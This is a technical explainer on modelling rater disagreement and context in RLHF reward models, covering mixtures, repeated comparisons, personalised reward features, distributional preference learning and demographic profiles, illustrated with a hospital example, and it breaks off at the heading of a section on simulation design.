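EM will return groups from almost any dataset, including one that contains no information about them. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that this lack of information arises in the common case where each anonymous rater makes one choice between two responses. Suppose half the raters have certain feature weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. If the first half choose a response with probability p, the second half choose it with probability 1 − p, so the overall rate is 50% for every pair. Raters who guessed every time would produce the same data, as would two equal-sized groups with any other opposite weights, so adding more raters doesn't help distinguish these cases.

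Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no test on anonymous forced choices can distinguish three explanations for an even split between a thorough answer and a brief one. Every rater may be wavering, half may always want the thorough answer and half always the brief one, or everyone may consider the answers equally good and pick one only because the form requires it. The first case calls for averaging out the noise, the second for personalising the system, and the third for asking a better question.

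Repeated choices by the same rater separate lasting disagreement from wavering. If Y₁ and Y₂ are one rater's two choices on the same pair, then

lasting disagreement = average of (Y₁ × Y₂) − (average of Y)²

Lasting disagreement is the variance, across raters, of each rater's average choice. It is twice the gap between how often two different raters disagree and how often one rater disagrees with themselves. In the hospital example, two randomly chosen clinicians disagree 50% of the time, but a clinician who judges the same pair twice within one shift disagrees with their first choice only 38% of the time. This gap of 12 percentage points corresponds to a lasting disagreement of 0.23. Finding out how many raters have no preference still requires giving them an option to abstain.

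The formula assumes that the two choices are independent given the rater's type, so a clinician who remembers the first answer and repeats it will make the disagreement look more lasting than it is. It also applies to only one pair at a time. At the levels of disagreement in Saravanan and colleagues' simulation, their formal guarantee would require about 9,000 repeated judgements of a single pair for 95% confidence. The guarantee is very cautious, and 64 or fewer were enough in the simulation, but most preference datasets contain no repeated judgements.

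Shirali and colleagues avoid the need for exact repeats. They train a second model on any two comparisons labelled by the same person, and it predicts the chance that one person would make two given choices. Because this model generalises across texts, developers can use it to predict choices on a hypothetical repeat of the same comparison, and so estimate how much score differences vary between raters. The estimate is approximate, and for the hospital's two answers it would give a variance of 0.93 when the true figure is 1.25. They also prove that if no comparisons are linked by rater, no method in the broad class that covers most practical fitting procedures can estimate this variance reliably.

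How many repeats are enough depends on the purpose. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, want to rank language models by average utility, with no assumption that users resemble each other. Their unit is not a person but a user working on a particular task, so the same user can have different preferences on another task. For each unit they count the wins W in d repeated comparisons. The obvious estimate of the score difference, ln(W/(d − W)), is infinite when one side wins every time, and capping it introduces a bias that shrinks slowly. They replace it with

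(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − W))

where an empty sum counts as zero. For a junior at low workload, whose true difference is 1.5, this estimate averages 1.13 with three repeats and 1.46 with ten. Since the bias shrinks exponentially, the repeats required grow only with the logarithm of the precision needed. Even that is more than most platforms have. Aiyer and Shao point out that a public chatbot-comparison site had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, fewer than three per user.

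### Asking for the best of three

When each rater can be asked only once, having them choose among three answers instead of two can reveal groups that were not recorded. Suppose half the clinicians give a long, a medium and a short answer scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. If each clinician compares two answers, every pair splits 50–50. If each picks the best of all three, the shares are 44% long, 12% medium and 44% short, whereas clinicians with no preference would pick each answer a third of the time. The medium answer's low share therefore reveals the split, even though each clinician chose only once and anonymously.

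Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that this works in general. If raters choose among three or more responses, and there are enough raters and enough variety in the responses, only one distribution of feature weights fits the data. The theorem assumes that scores are a weighted sum of known features and that the responses people see don't depend on their preferences. The second assumption would fail at a hospital where senior staff handle the difficult questions.

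The practical gain so far is modest. The simulation used three personality types, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per user. For the opposed types, EM predicted 52% and 55% of choices correctly when trained on pairs, and 58% for both when trained on choices among three. Models trained on a large dataset with the true types reached 76% and 77%. Data that can identify the groups in principle may still be too noisy for a neural network to find them. The information is easy to collect, however. InstructGPT's contractors already ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a developer who splits such rankings into unlinked pairs loses the information that distinguishes a divided group from an indifferent one.

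It also suffices for each rater to make many varied choices between two responses, because each rater's weights can then be estimated separately. But each rater has to make at least as many choices as there are features. InstructGPT's reward model has 4,096 features, so every clinician would have to make thousands of choices.

### Shared features with personal weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, reduce this number by having all raters share a short list of learned features. The score that rater h gives to a response is

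r(x, y, h) = φ(x, y) · w_h

where φ(x, y) is a list of perhaps 32 numbers computed from the text, and w_h is the rater's own list of weights. The dot stands for the same weighted sum as in the bilinear score. That model computes a rater's weights from recorded facts, whereas this one estimates them from the rater's choices.

Developers train the features and the raters' weights together on comparisons labelled with rater IDs. For a new rater, they freeze the features and fit only that rater's weights, using ordinary logistic regression on the differences in features between chosen and rejected responses. This regression has a single best solution, so its result does not depend on the starting point, whereas EM's can. In simulations, 10 choices were enough to predict about 70% of a new rater's judgements, and 30 choices gave better predictions.

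The features must be learned from data that distinguishes the raters. When Barreto and colleagues trained an ordinary pooled model and then refitted only its last layer to each new rater, it did no better than it had before refitting. Pooled training doesn't favor a feature that half the raters like and half dislike, because such a feature doesn't help predict the average choice. A hospital that discards rater IDs before training can't easily recover these features by collecting a few choices from each clinician later.

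Barreto and colleagues also analyse how to spend a fixed labelling budget. With m raters who make n comparisons each, their bound on the gap between training loss and true loss is roughly proportional to

√((W/n + B) / m)

where W is the variance of the loss within a rater and B is its variance between raters. More comparisons per rater shrink only W/n, while more raters shrink everything. If W and B are equal, 1,000 raters with one comparison each give a bound less than half as large as 100 raters with ten each.

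The bound describes how well a model's training loss represents its loss on the whole population. It doesn't guarantee that one choice is enough to learn a rater's weights, so it is consistent with the finding that one choice per rater cannot reveal groups. A sensible dataset would have many raters, each with at least a handful of choices.

### Placing a new rater without refitting

Other methods use a neural network encoder to turn a rater's choices directly into a latent variable, a short list of numbers that summarises the rater's preferences. In *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024) encode each choice separately, average the results and pass the average to the reward model along with the response. During training, they repeatedly pick a rater, encode some of that rater's choices and train the model to predict the others. The encoder can then summarise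 a new rater's preferences from their choices without further fitting.

They tested this on two simulated types of rater who agree on half of all pairs. With no choices from a rater, the model was right 75.2% of the time, about the best possible without knowing the type. Accuracy rose to 80.0% after one choice, 88.2% after three and 97.2% after ten. The simulated raters never made mistakes, so one choice is enough to reveal the type, but only if it is on a pair where the types disagree. A model that used the choices perfectly would therefore average 87.5% after one random choice. A hospital could learn more from each new clinician's first choices by starting with pairs on which its staff are known to disagree.

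A rater's position is uncertain after only a few choices, and several 2026 methods try to account for this. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses the encoder to infer a distribution over a new rater's preferences instead of a single point, then derives the weights on shared reward functions from that distribution. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the latent variable rescales and shifts the representation of the response. It has less influence when it is uncertain, so the model falls back towards a shared score, much as a hierarchical model shrinks the estimates for small groups. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt well from a few examples.

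Adapting a reward model to a user can also make it worse. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) adapted several models to five simulated users with 50 examples each. Two earlier mixture models got worse after adapting, while a version that uses only a few of its component reward models at a time improved. Five simulated users is a small sample, but the result is a reason to check that a personalised model performs better than its unadapted version.

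### Reward models that read past choices

A language model can also take a rater's earlier comparisons as part of its input, without an encoder or personal weights. This approach, called in-context learning, has the advantage that developers can add or remove choices at any time. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a measure of uncertainty by predicting a Beta distribution (a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1) for the probability that one response beats another. The method assumes that all the example choices reflect the same criterion.

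Evidence suggests that models often use these examples for the wrong reason. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a user's past comparisons to describe someone with the opposite taste. On average, 86% of previously correct predictions stayed the same. A perfect model might keep some of them, since certain responses are better for nearly everyone, but it should change far more than 14%. The models did use the examples, since including them raised training accuracy on one dataset from about 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models rely on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before, and found that simple changes to the prompt did not help.

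Their remedy is to write each past choice into a small set of the model's weights before it scores anything new:

new weights = old weights + η × v × (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, v is a direction derived from the layer that outputs the score, and η is the step size. The update raises the scores of responses that resemble the chosen one and lowers the scores of those that resemble the rejected one. Swapping the labels reverses the update, so the labels always affect the scores. The method was up to 5.85 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative.

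Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that choices alone, however many, are not enough for in-context adaptation, but their proof covers only a simplified one-layer transformer. This model averages a rater's choices and applies a fixed linear map to the average. The average grows more slowly as preferences get stronger, so no single map is right for every rater. With one feature, a map that is right for a rater whose score difference is 1 would estimate a difference of 3 as about 2, and so predict a choice probability of 88% instead of 95%. The limit comes from the simplified architecture, since a more flexible network could undo this distortion and Chidambaram and colleagues' result shows that enough varied choices by one person determine the weights.

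Sun, Xu and Wei propose adding response times, since people usually decide faster when their preference is strong. This could reduce the number of choices needed, but it is risky when workload varies. A clinician with a full waiting room answers quickly even when the preference is weak, so the model could wrongly infer a strong one.

### Giving each response a distribution of scores

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, requires no rater IDs. It doesn't try to find out who belongs to which group. Instead, it gives each response a range of scores that represents how its value varies with everything hidden from the model. In the mean-and-variance version, the score of response a follows a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a), and the network outputs both numbers. The loss for one comparison is

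−log Φ((μ(chosen) − μ(rejected)) / √(σ(chosen)² + σ(rejected)²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It plays the part that the logistic function plays in Bradley-Terry, except that the spread can differ from one response to another.

The model infers the spread of a response's score from comparisons with a range of other responses. Suppose a response has a mean score of 0, and raters compare it with a weak response at −2 and a strong one at +2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the first response also has a standard deviation of 0.5, it beats the weak one 99.8% of the time and almost never beats the strong one. If its standard deviation is 3, it beats them 74% and 26% of the time. A response that sometimes loses to poor answers and sometimes beats excellent ones probably divides people.

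To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt the r² statistic from regression:

r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average of σ²)

The variance and the average are taken over responses. An r² of 1 means the text accounts for all the variation in scores, and lower values mean hidden context accounts for more of it. The test used HH-RLHF, where the hidden context was whether raters were judging helpfulness or harmlessness. The categorical version in the last column replaces the normal distribution with probabilities for a fixed set of score levels.

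| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected that the combined data mixed two standards, though neither was given the instruction behind any label. But there is no general threshold for a worrying r². A value of 0.53 corresponds to mixed objectives in one column and a single objective in the other, so developers can compare values only when they come from the same version and similar responses.

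The spread can also guide the system's behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the bottom 1% of their score distributions instead of the mean, which penalises responses that some raters would strongly dislike. With the categorical version, this reduced the share of jailbreak prompts for which the harmful response scored higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The improvement came from the cautious ranking, because both versions did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary combined model (25.1%) when responses were ranked by the mean. At the hospital, the same rule would penalise thorough answers simply because clinicians disagree about them.

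An r² below 1 doesn't prove that groups exist. Siththaranjan and colleagues count irrational and noisy decisions as hidden context, so a response that is hard to judge can get the same wide distribution as one that groups of raters disagree about. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise does not assume that its fitted scale recovers annotation noise. It cites as related work MixDPO (Imai and colleagues, 2026), which learns how sensitivity to preferences is distributed across a population.

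The loss also treats the two scores in a comparison as independent, although a busy shift lowers the scores of all long answers together. Suppose two long answers each have a standard deviation of 2 and their means differ by 1. The model predicts that raters choose the better answer 64% of the time, even if every clinician, busy or rested, agrees on which is better. Kobalczyk and colleagues also point out that we cannot infer a particular person's preferences from a score distribution for each response.

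### When one rater moves between groups

Mixtures, personal weights and encoders normally treat a rater's preferences as fixed. The first step of EM multiplies the probabilities of all of a rater's choices under the same group's scores, whether the rater made them in one afternoon or over a year. Saravanan and colleagues likewise assume that a repeat comes from the same stable type.

In the hospital example, juniors choose the thorough answer 60% of the time and seniors 40%, averaged over equal numbers of busy and quiet shifts. Under this assumption, a two-group mixture with plenty of choices from each clinician would find these two groups, with score differences of +0.40 and −0.40, but the workload effect of 2.0 would look like random noise in their choices. Even perfect knowledge of the groups would improve predictions only as much as a record of seniority, and far less than a record of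 workload. With fewer choices from each clinician, the inferred groups would also become unreliable. A junior who made ten comparisons, all on busy shifts, and chose the thorough answer in four of them would be given only a 31% chance of belonging to the junior group.

Repeats can expose the problem if the hospital schedules them both within and between shifts:

| Who judges the same pair twice | How often the two choices differ |
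|---|---|
| One clinician, within a shift | 38% |
| One clinician, on two randomly chosen shifts | 48% |
| Two randomly chosen clinicians | 50% |

The two-point gap between the last rows reflects lasting differences between people, while the ten-point gap between the first rows reflects something that changes from shift to shift. A hospital that repeated comparisons only weeks apart would see 48% and 50%, and might conclude that its clinicians hardly differ and mostly guess.

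The remedy is to give each session its own latent state, in addition to the rater's lasting group. EM can then estimate the probability of each state from that session's choices alone. Suppose the model has already learned how juniors choose in two states, and a junior picks the brief answer in four of five comparisons during one session. If both states are equally common, the probability that this was a high-workload session is 98%. This method requires session IDs or timestamps and several comparisons per session, but no record of workload. The labelling problem remains, because the second state might reflect harder questions or a different interface. Comparing the inferred states with even a few weeks of the staffing schedule would help to show whether they reflect workload.

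Models that take past choices as input could handle changing judgements more simply by using only choices from the current session. Sun, Xu and Wei give changes in one person's preferences as a reason for adapting in context. If the input mixes choices from busy and quiet shifts, the examples don't all follow the same criterion, and the model will tend to predict an average judgement that fits neither kind of shift.

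## Giving the reward model a written description of the rater or situation

Past choices give a reward model only indirect evidence about a clinician's situation. Since most reward models are built on language models, developers can also state the situation in words, for example "the reader is a senior clinician with two minutes". The score becomes r(x, z, y), where z is the description, and the Bradley-Terry formula compares r(x, z, y) with r(x, z, y′).

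### How a description differs from a number

The description appears in both scores, but it doesn't cancel as a plain workload term does, because the language model processes it together with each response. The same words can raise the score of a short answer and lower that of a long one. In the bilinear model, developers choose which facts to include and add a product term by hand if workload matters less for seniors. A text model can in principle combine anything in the description with anything in the response, including combinations no developer thought of.

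A language model that reads a written description of the rater or situation can score responses even when that description never occurred in the preference data. A model that uses numerical weights for rater groups has no weight for pharmacists if it has no data on them. A language model has already learned from a lot of text about pharmacists, which will affect the score and may make it more or less accurate. Developers have no coefficient to inspect, so to find out what a description does, they have to change the words and see how the scores change.

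Each training example consists of a prompt, a description of the rater or situation, two responses and a choice. A hospital, for example, could write the descriptions from its records. For the model to learn to use them, the data must include cases in which changing the description changes which response wins. If the same response wins whatever the description says, a model that ignores the description has the same log loss as one that uses it.

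### Choosing a context, then judging within it

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, created a large dataset of such cases. They note that human annotators often agree on only about 65% of comparisons, and they attribute much of the disagreement to missing information. They borrow the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between "basic" value judgements, which are meant to hold in all circumstances, and "non-basic" ones, which are not. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and a rater who doesn't know has to guess.

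They therefore split the problem into choosing a context and judging the responses within it. Let Δ(c) be the true score difference in the actual context c, let Δ̂ be the model's estimate, and let ĉ be the context that the model assumes. Then

total error ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The first term is the error in judging within the right context, and the second is the error added by assuming the wrong context. For a busy junior in the hospital example, the true difference between the thorough and the brief answer is −0.5. Suppose a model estimates −0.2 for busy juniors and +1.2 for rested ones. If it uses the estimate for busy juniors, it is off by 0.3 and still correctly ranks the brief answer higher. If it uses the estimate for rested juniors, it is off by 0.3 + 1.4 = 1.7 and ranks the thorough answer higher.

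Pitis and colleagues conclude that developers might do better to spend some of their labelling budget on recording contexts instead of ranking more responses to ambiguous prompts. The bound doesn't show which contexts are worth recording. A context such as "the preferred response is the second one" makes judging trivial, but then all the difficulty lies in choosing the context.

### Pairs in which the better response flips

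For the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) dataset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two good responses to each prompt and two contexts, each favoring a different response. In one case, a user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of the pizza industry. The first is better for a student in a nutrition class, and the second for a student entering a business competition. Each pair of responses appears once with each context, so a model that ignores the context can get only about half of the comparisons right.

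The contexts are either "criteria", which state directly what the response should do, or "scenarios", which describe a situation from which the model must infer what would help. The researchers judged 100 examples of each without seeing the labels, and agreed with the labels on 97% of the criteria and 95% of the scenarios. They then fine-tuned an existing reward model, based on the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, on about 20,000 of these examples and 13,000 ordinary comparisons. Multifaceted Bench, in the last column, is another group's dataset in which the preferred response also depends on the context.

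| Accuracy with context | RPR criteria | RPR scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Same model, fine-tuned on reversals | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

Without the context, all four models scored between 50% and 52% on all three datasets. The fine-tuned model had an advantage on RPR because its training examples came from the same process, so the 11-point rise on Multifaceted Bench is better evidence.

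The type of training data mattered more than the amount. When Pitis and colleagues instead trained the Mistral model on 40,000 comparisons from a dataset where the context seldom changes which response wins, its accuracy on Multifaceted Bench fell from 67.9% to 64.1%.

To test whether models would follow a context that contradicts ordinary preferences, they also added an instruction to rate poor responses higher. A model that followed it would disagree with most of the choices users had made on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. The original Mistral reward model still agreed with 65% of those choices, the fine-tuned version with 52% and GPT-4 Turbo with 39%. Wang and colleagues later found a similar insensitivity when they swapped the labels on users' past choices.

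The benefit on real comparisons is harder to judge. When GPT-4 wrote a plausible context for each Chatbot Arena comparison, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 saw which response the user had chosen before writing the context, but a context written this way can reveal the user's choice to the model.

A single description can also cover many prompts. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the test set as five invented users would. The fine-tuned model matched 53% of these labels without a profile and 80% with one. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred the profile from the user's choices, the model matched 64% of the labels with two choices and 76% with 32. GPT-4 Turbo produced the profiles, the labels and the inferred descriptions, so real users may be harder to describe.

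A context seems to work better the more directly it states what the reader needs. Before fine-tuning, the Mistral reward model scored 87% with criteria, 75% with scenarios and 71% with profiles, although the profile test used different labels. A hospital might therefore get better results from "give the dose first, in two lines" than from "senior clinician".

### Longer profiles

In later tests, models struggled to pick out the relevant part of a long profile. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 288 user profiles, each with about 200 statements of values, based on answers to the World Values Survey, and four statements of style. Given the full profile, the best model picked the response that matched it about 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%, partly because the team kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly in that condition.

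When a user's values favoured one response and their preferred style favoured the other, all six models chose the response that matched the style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. This bias remained when the profile contained just four statements of each kind. Without a profile, five of the six models also tended to favour longer responses, so a note that the reader has two minutes would have to overcome that tendency.

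Raw records can even make a general reward model less accurate. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave models a user's ten most relevant past questions, and accuracy fell below the baseline without any profile. When a separate model first turned the history into written criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded that baseline. Their benchmark is less strict than RPR, since the best model scored up to 76% without any information about the user, which they attribute to overlap between personal and general criteria. Human raters also found the rejected responses somewhat less helpful, rating them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with about 4.9 for the chosen ones.

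Demographic facts seem to provide little information about a user's preferences. *SynthesizeMe!* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) found that language models prompted with a user's demographics predicted only 54–55% of choices in PRISM, where guessing would get 50%. Written personas inferred from a user's past choices significantly improved the prompted models and slightly improved trained reward models.

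### Describing raters by demographic group

Most tests of demographic descriptions use ratings of single texts, such as how offensive a comment is. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) instead tested seven reward models by having them score the answer options in opinion surveys. The models differed in how closely they matched public opinion overall, but when demographic groups were ranked by how closely each model matched them, the order tended to be similar across models. Yang found no evidence that prompts could steer the models away from these biases.

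Training on demographic descriptions appears to help more than prompting with them, but the improvement can be misleading. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, with the kind of scoring layer that reward models use, on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators. Adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved predictions for annotators who were in the training data. Adding an arbitrary ID number for each annotator improved these predictions much more, and adding both was no better than adding the ID alone. Neither the demographics nor the ID improved predictions for new annotators.

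The demographic descriptions helped mainly with annotators whose combination of attributes was unique, so the model could use the description to identify the individual. The same could happen at a hospital where only one senior pharmacist works nights. To find out whether a model has learned what pharmacists prefer or what that one person prefers, the hospital has to test it on clinicians who supplied no training data.

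#### Who gains and who loses

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, asked whether giving a model a demographic profile moves its ratings towards the group's actual ratings. They prompted 23 open models to rate how offensive, polite or intimate a text was on a five-point scale. Their alignment score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how much of the predicted rating distribution would have to move, and how far along the scale, to match the group's.

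The 11 base models, which were trained only to predict text, gained 0.014 on average with profiles, and the gain was positive for every race, gender and education group. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, which were trained further to follow instructions, profiles helped five, made no difference to two and hurt five. The base models had more room to improve, because without a profile they were 0.077 behind their instruction-tuned versions. Larger models were no better at using the profiles.

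Profiles improved instruction-tuned models' alignment with White annotators, men, and people with a high-school or college education, but reduced it for Black and Asian annotators, women, and people with graduate degrees. The largest drop was on offensiveness, where a profile of a Black annotator lowered alignment with Black annotators by 0.074, equivalent to moving about 30% of the predicted ratings one step further from the group's own.

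The direction of the shifts suggests stereotyping. On a scale from 0 to 1, Occhipinti and colleagues compared how far each group's average rating was from the overall average with how far the group's profile shifted the instruction-tuned models' ratings.

| Group and task | Real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
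| White annotators, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian annotators, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

With profiles, the models exaggerated the real difference for Black annotators, showed a difference for women where there was almost none, and shifted in the wrong direction for Asian annotators on politeness. Some of the gains were also accidental, because models without profiles rated politeness at 0.38 on average, while people rated it at 0.58, so almost any upward shift improved the match.

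These results don't transfer directly to comparisons, because a shift that is the same for both responses cancels out. A stereotype distorts a reward model only if it affects the two responses differently. For example, the belief that senior doctors want long answers would favor the longer response.

#### Individuals, groups and reasoning

In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why demographic descriptions help in some studies and not in others. They tested prompted and trained models on three datasets of offensiveness ratings. Adding a description made almost no difference when the models predicted individual annotators' ratings. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to offensive and inoffensive texts, went from 58.7% to 58.9% with prompting and from 58.3% to 58.0% with training. Descriptions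 did improve predictions of group averages, reducing the mean squared error from 0.263 to 0.230 with prompting and from 0.198 to 0.179 with training.

Their explanation is that each person's rating includes variation that demographics cannot predict. If this variation has variance σ², averaging n people's ratings reduces it to σ²/n, so a small difference between groups becomes visible. No single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in ratings of the same text. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

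The group averages may hide losses like those Occhipinti and colleagues found. Part of the gain may also have little to do with which group the profile names. With a profile in the prompt, models were less likely to predict that nearly everyone would find a text harmless, which also improved their estimates of overall opinion. Giving models randomly chosen profiles would help separate this effect from gains that depend on the group named.

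Wang, Zhang and colleagues also had models reason in writing about how the annotator's background might affect their view of the text. Models given a profile without this reasoning step usually predicted no difference from overall opinion, while models that reasoned did better than chance at predicting which groups would deviate. In one example, a model predicted that a Japanese annotator would find a historically sensitive text offensive, although Japanese annotators generally rated texts as less offensive than other annotators did. Nobody would have coded this sort of interaction in advance. But even on the strongest cases, prompted models were less than four percentage points better than chance at predicting the direction of such interactions, and trained models did not reliably beat chance.

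### Learning a community's weights from its votes

Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, use named attributes but learn from a community's behaviour how much each one matters. Their data are pairs of Reddit comments, and the preferred comment is the one with more net votes. They chose 19 attributes. Nine cover style and social norms, such as verbosity and sarcasm, and ten cover cultural values, such as tradition.

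To train a small model to detect each attribute, they had a large language model rewrite comments with more or less of that attribute and as little other change as possible. The preference model then combines the text with the attributes:

combined representation = h(x, y) + α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α₁₉h₁₉

Here h(x, y) represents the post and comment, and each hᵢ comes from one attribute detector. The weights α are positive, add up to 1, and depend on the post and comment. Averaging them over a community shows which attributes matter most there. Verbosity had the most weight in a forum where users answer history questions, and sarcasm in one about malicious compliance.

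PrefPalette correctly predicted 84.9% of preferences across 45 communities, compared with 80.9% for an ordinary reward model and 57.9% for GPT-4o. Removing the attributes lowered its accuracy only slightly, to 83.7%. On comments from a later period, PrefPalette's accuracy fell to 69.3%. The attribute weights are easy to overinterpret. A positive weight shows that an attribute matters but not whether the community likes it, and the correlation between verbosity and votes in the history forum was only 0.12.

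This method would appeal to a hospital because the weights would come from what each ward's clinicians chose, rather than from what a language model associates with the ward's name. But votes reflect a community as a whole, so the method would average over busy and quiet shifts unless the hospital separated them.

### What a description could add at the hospital

If the hospital cares only about workload and seniority, the bilinear model represents its clinicians with three numbers (1.5, −2 and −1). A text model would need far more data to learn the same thing. Descriptions are useful when situations like "covering for a colleague, with a patient she has never met" are too varied for a table. The fine-tuned model scored 96% on RPR scenarios, which shows that a reward model can handle such variety, at least when a language model wrote both the situations and the answers.

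A stereotype can do harm by exaggerating a real effect. In the hospital example, seniority lowers the score difference by 1.0, from +1.5 to +0.5 at low workload. If the word "senior" lowered it by 1.54 instead, the same proportional exaggeration as for Black annotators on offensiveness, the difference would be −0.04. The system would lean towards the brief answer for senior staff with a low workload, who prefer the thorough one.

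An accurate description of a group still leaves out the differences within it. Suppose rested seniors' score differences have a mean of +0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. About 37% of them would prefer the brief answer, but the same description applies to all of them. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) address this problem by having a language model write several perspectives for each group. Their error in predicting national survey answers was 8% to 26% lower than that of an earlier method with one distribution per community. They had no data on how common each perspective was within its group, so they weighted the perspectives equally.

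None of these studies varied workload or professional seniority in the description. Occhipinti and colleagues' profiles, for instance, contained only gender, age, race and education. Age is a poor substitute for seniority, and nothing in the profiles could capture a workload that changes between shifts. A hospital therefore can't tell from these results whether adding "a senior clinician with two minutes" to the description would move the scores by the right amount.

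The hospital could test this by scoring the same pairs of answers under all four combinations of seniority and workload, then comparing the score differences with the choices of its own clinicians who were not in the training data. Some pairs should differ only in accuracy, to check that describing a busy reader does not make the wrong answer score higher. Rewording each description would show whether the scores depend on the situation described or on the exact words.

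## Comparing models on synthetic raters

The hospital can't observe its clinicians' true preferences, so it can't check directly whether a model has estimated the effect of workload correctly. Researchers get around this by simulating raters with preferences they choose, sampling choices from those preferences, and testing which models recover them.

### Running a simulation

A simulation that compares a pooled model with contextual ones has six steps:

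1. Choose the true scores, including how much workload and seniority change them.
2. Give each synthetic rater a group and each judgement a context.
3. Compute the probability of each choice and draw the choice at random. For a rested junior, the computer picks the thorough answer if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.818.
4. Fit the rival models to the same choices, giving each model only the facts it is supposed to have.
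5. Test the fitted models on new draws, and compare their estimates with the true scores.
6. Start again with new random numbers.

The repetition matters because one run can favour the worse model by luck. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) compares the standard model with a variant over 1,000 trials and applies a significance test to the results. Researchers can also remove the luck from the test in step 5 by using the true probabilities instead of drawn choices, which is impossible with real raters. When the true values are too complicated to work out by hand, researchers can estimate them from a very large sample. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) gets its true scores by averaging over a million fresh contexts.

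### Four models of the clinicians

Suppose the computer draws equal numbers of choices from the four kinds of clinician, and each model has unlimited training data. A model that knows only the workload learns that clinicians choose the thorough answer 72% of the time on quiet shifts and 28% on busy ones. Its expected log loss is the same on both kinds of shift:

−0.72 × ln 0.72 − 0.28 × ln 0.28 = 0.593

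The same calculation for the other models gives:

| Facts the model has | Predicted chance of the thorough answer | Expected log loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pooled) | 50% for everyone | 0.693 | 50% |
| Seniority | 60% for juniors, 40% for seniors | 0.674 | 60% |
| Workload | 72% on quiet shifts, 28% on busy ones | 0.593 | 72% |
| Both | 82% and 38% for juniors, 62% and 18% for seniors | 0.569 | 72% |

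Accuracy is how often clinicians pick the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. Juniors and seniors both lean towards the thorough answer on quiet shifts and the brief one on busy shifts, so once the model is given the workload, seniority never changes which answer is more likely. Seniority changes only how strongly they lean, which accuracy doesn't measure.

The difference still affects the trained system. Suppose the starting model gives both answers equally often and β = 0.5. If the reward model uses only workload, the trained system's odds of giving the thorough answer on a quiet shift are about 7 to 1 for everyone. If the reward model also uses seniority, the odds are 20 to 1 for juniors and less than 3 to 1 for seniors.

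Detecting small gains in log loss takes a fair amount of data. Adding seniority to a model that already uses workload improves log loss by 0.024 on average, but the gain varies across comparisons with a standard deviation of about 0.21. A standard significance test would need about 620 real test choices to detect this gain 80% of the time, and about 140 to detect the gain from adding workload to the pooled model.

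A proper simulation would also have many pairs of answers that vary in length, accuracy and other features. A single pair makes the test too easy, because a model with a separate number for each kind of clinician can match any four percentages.

### What to vary

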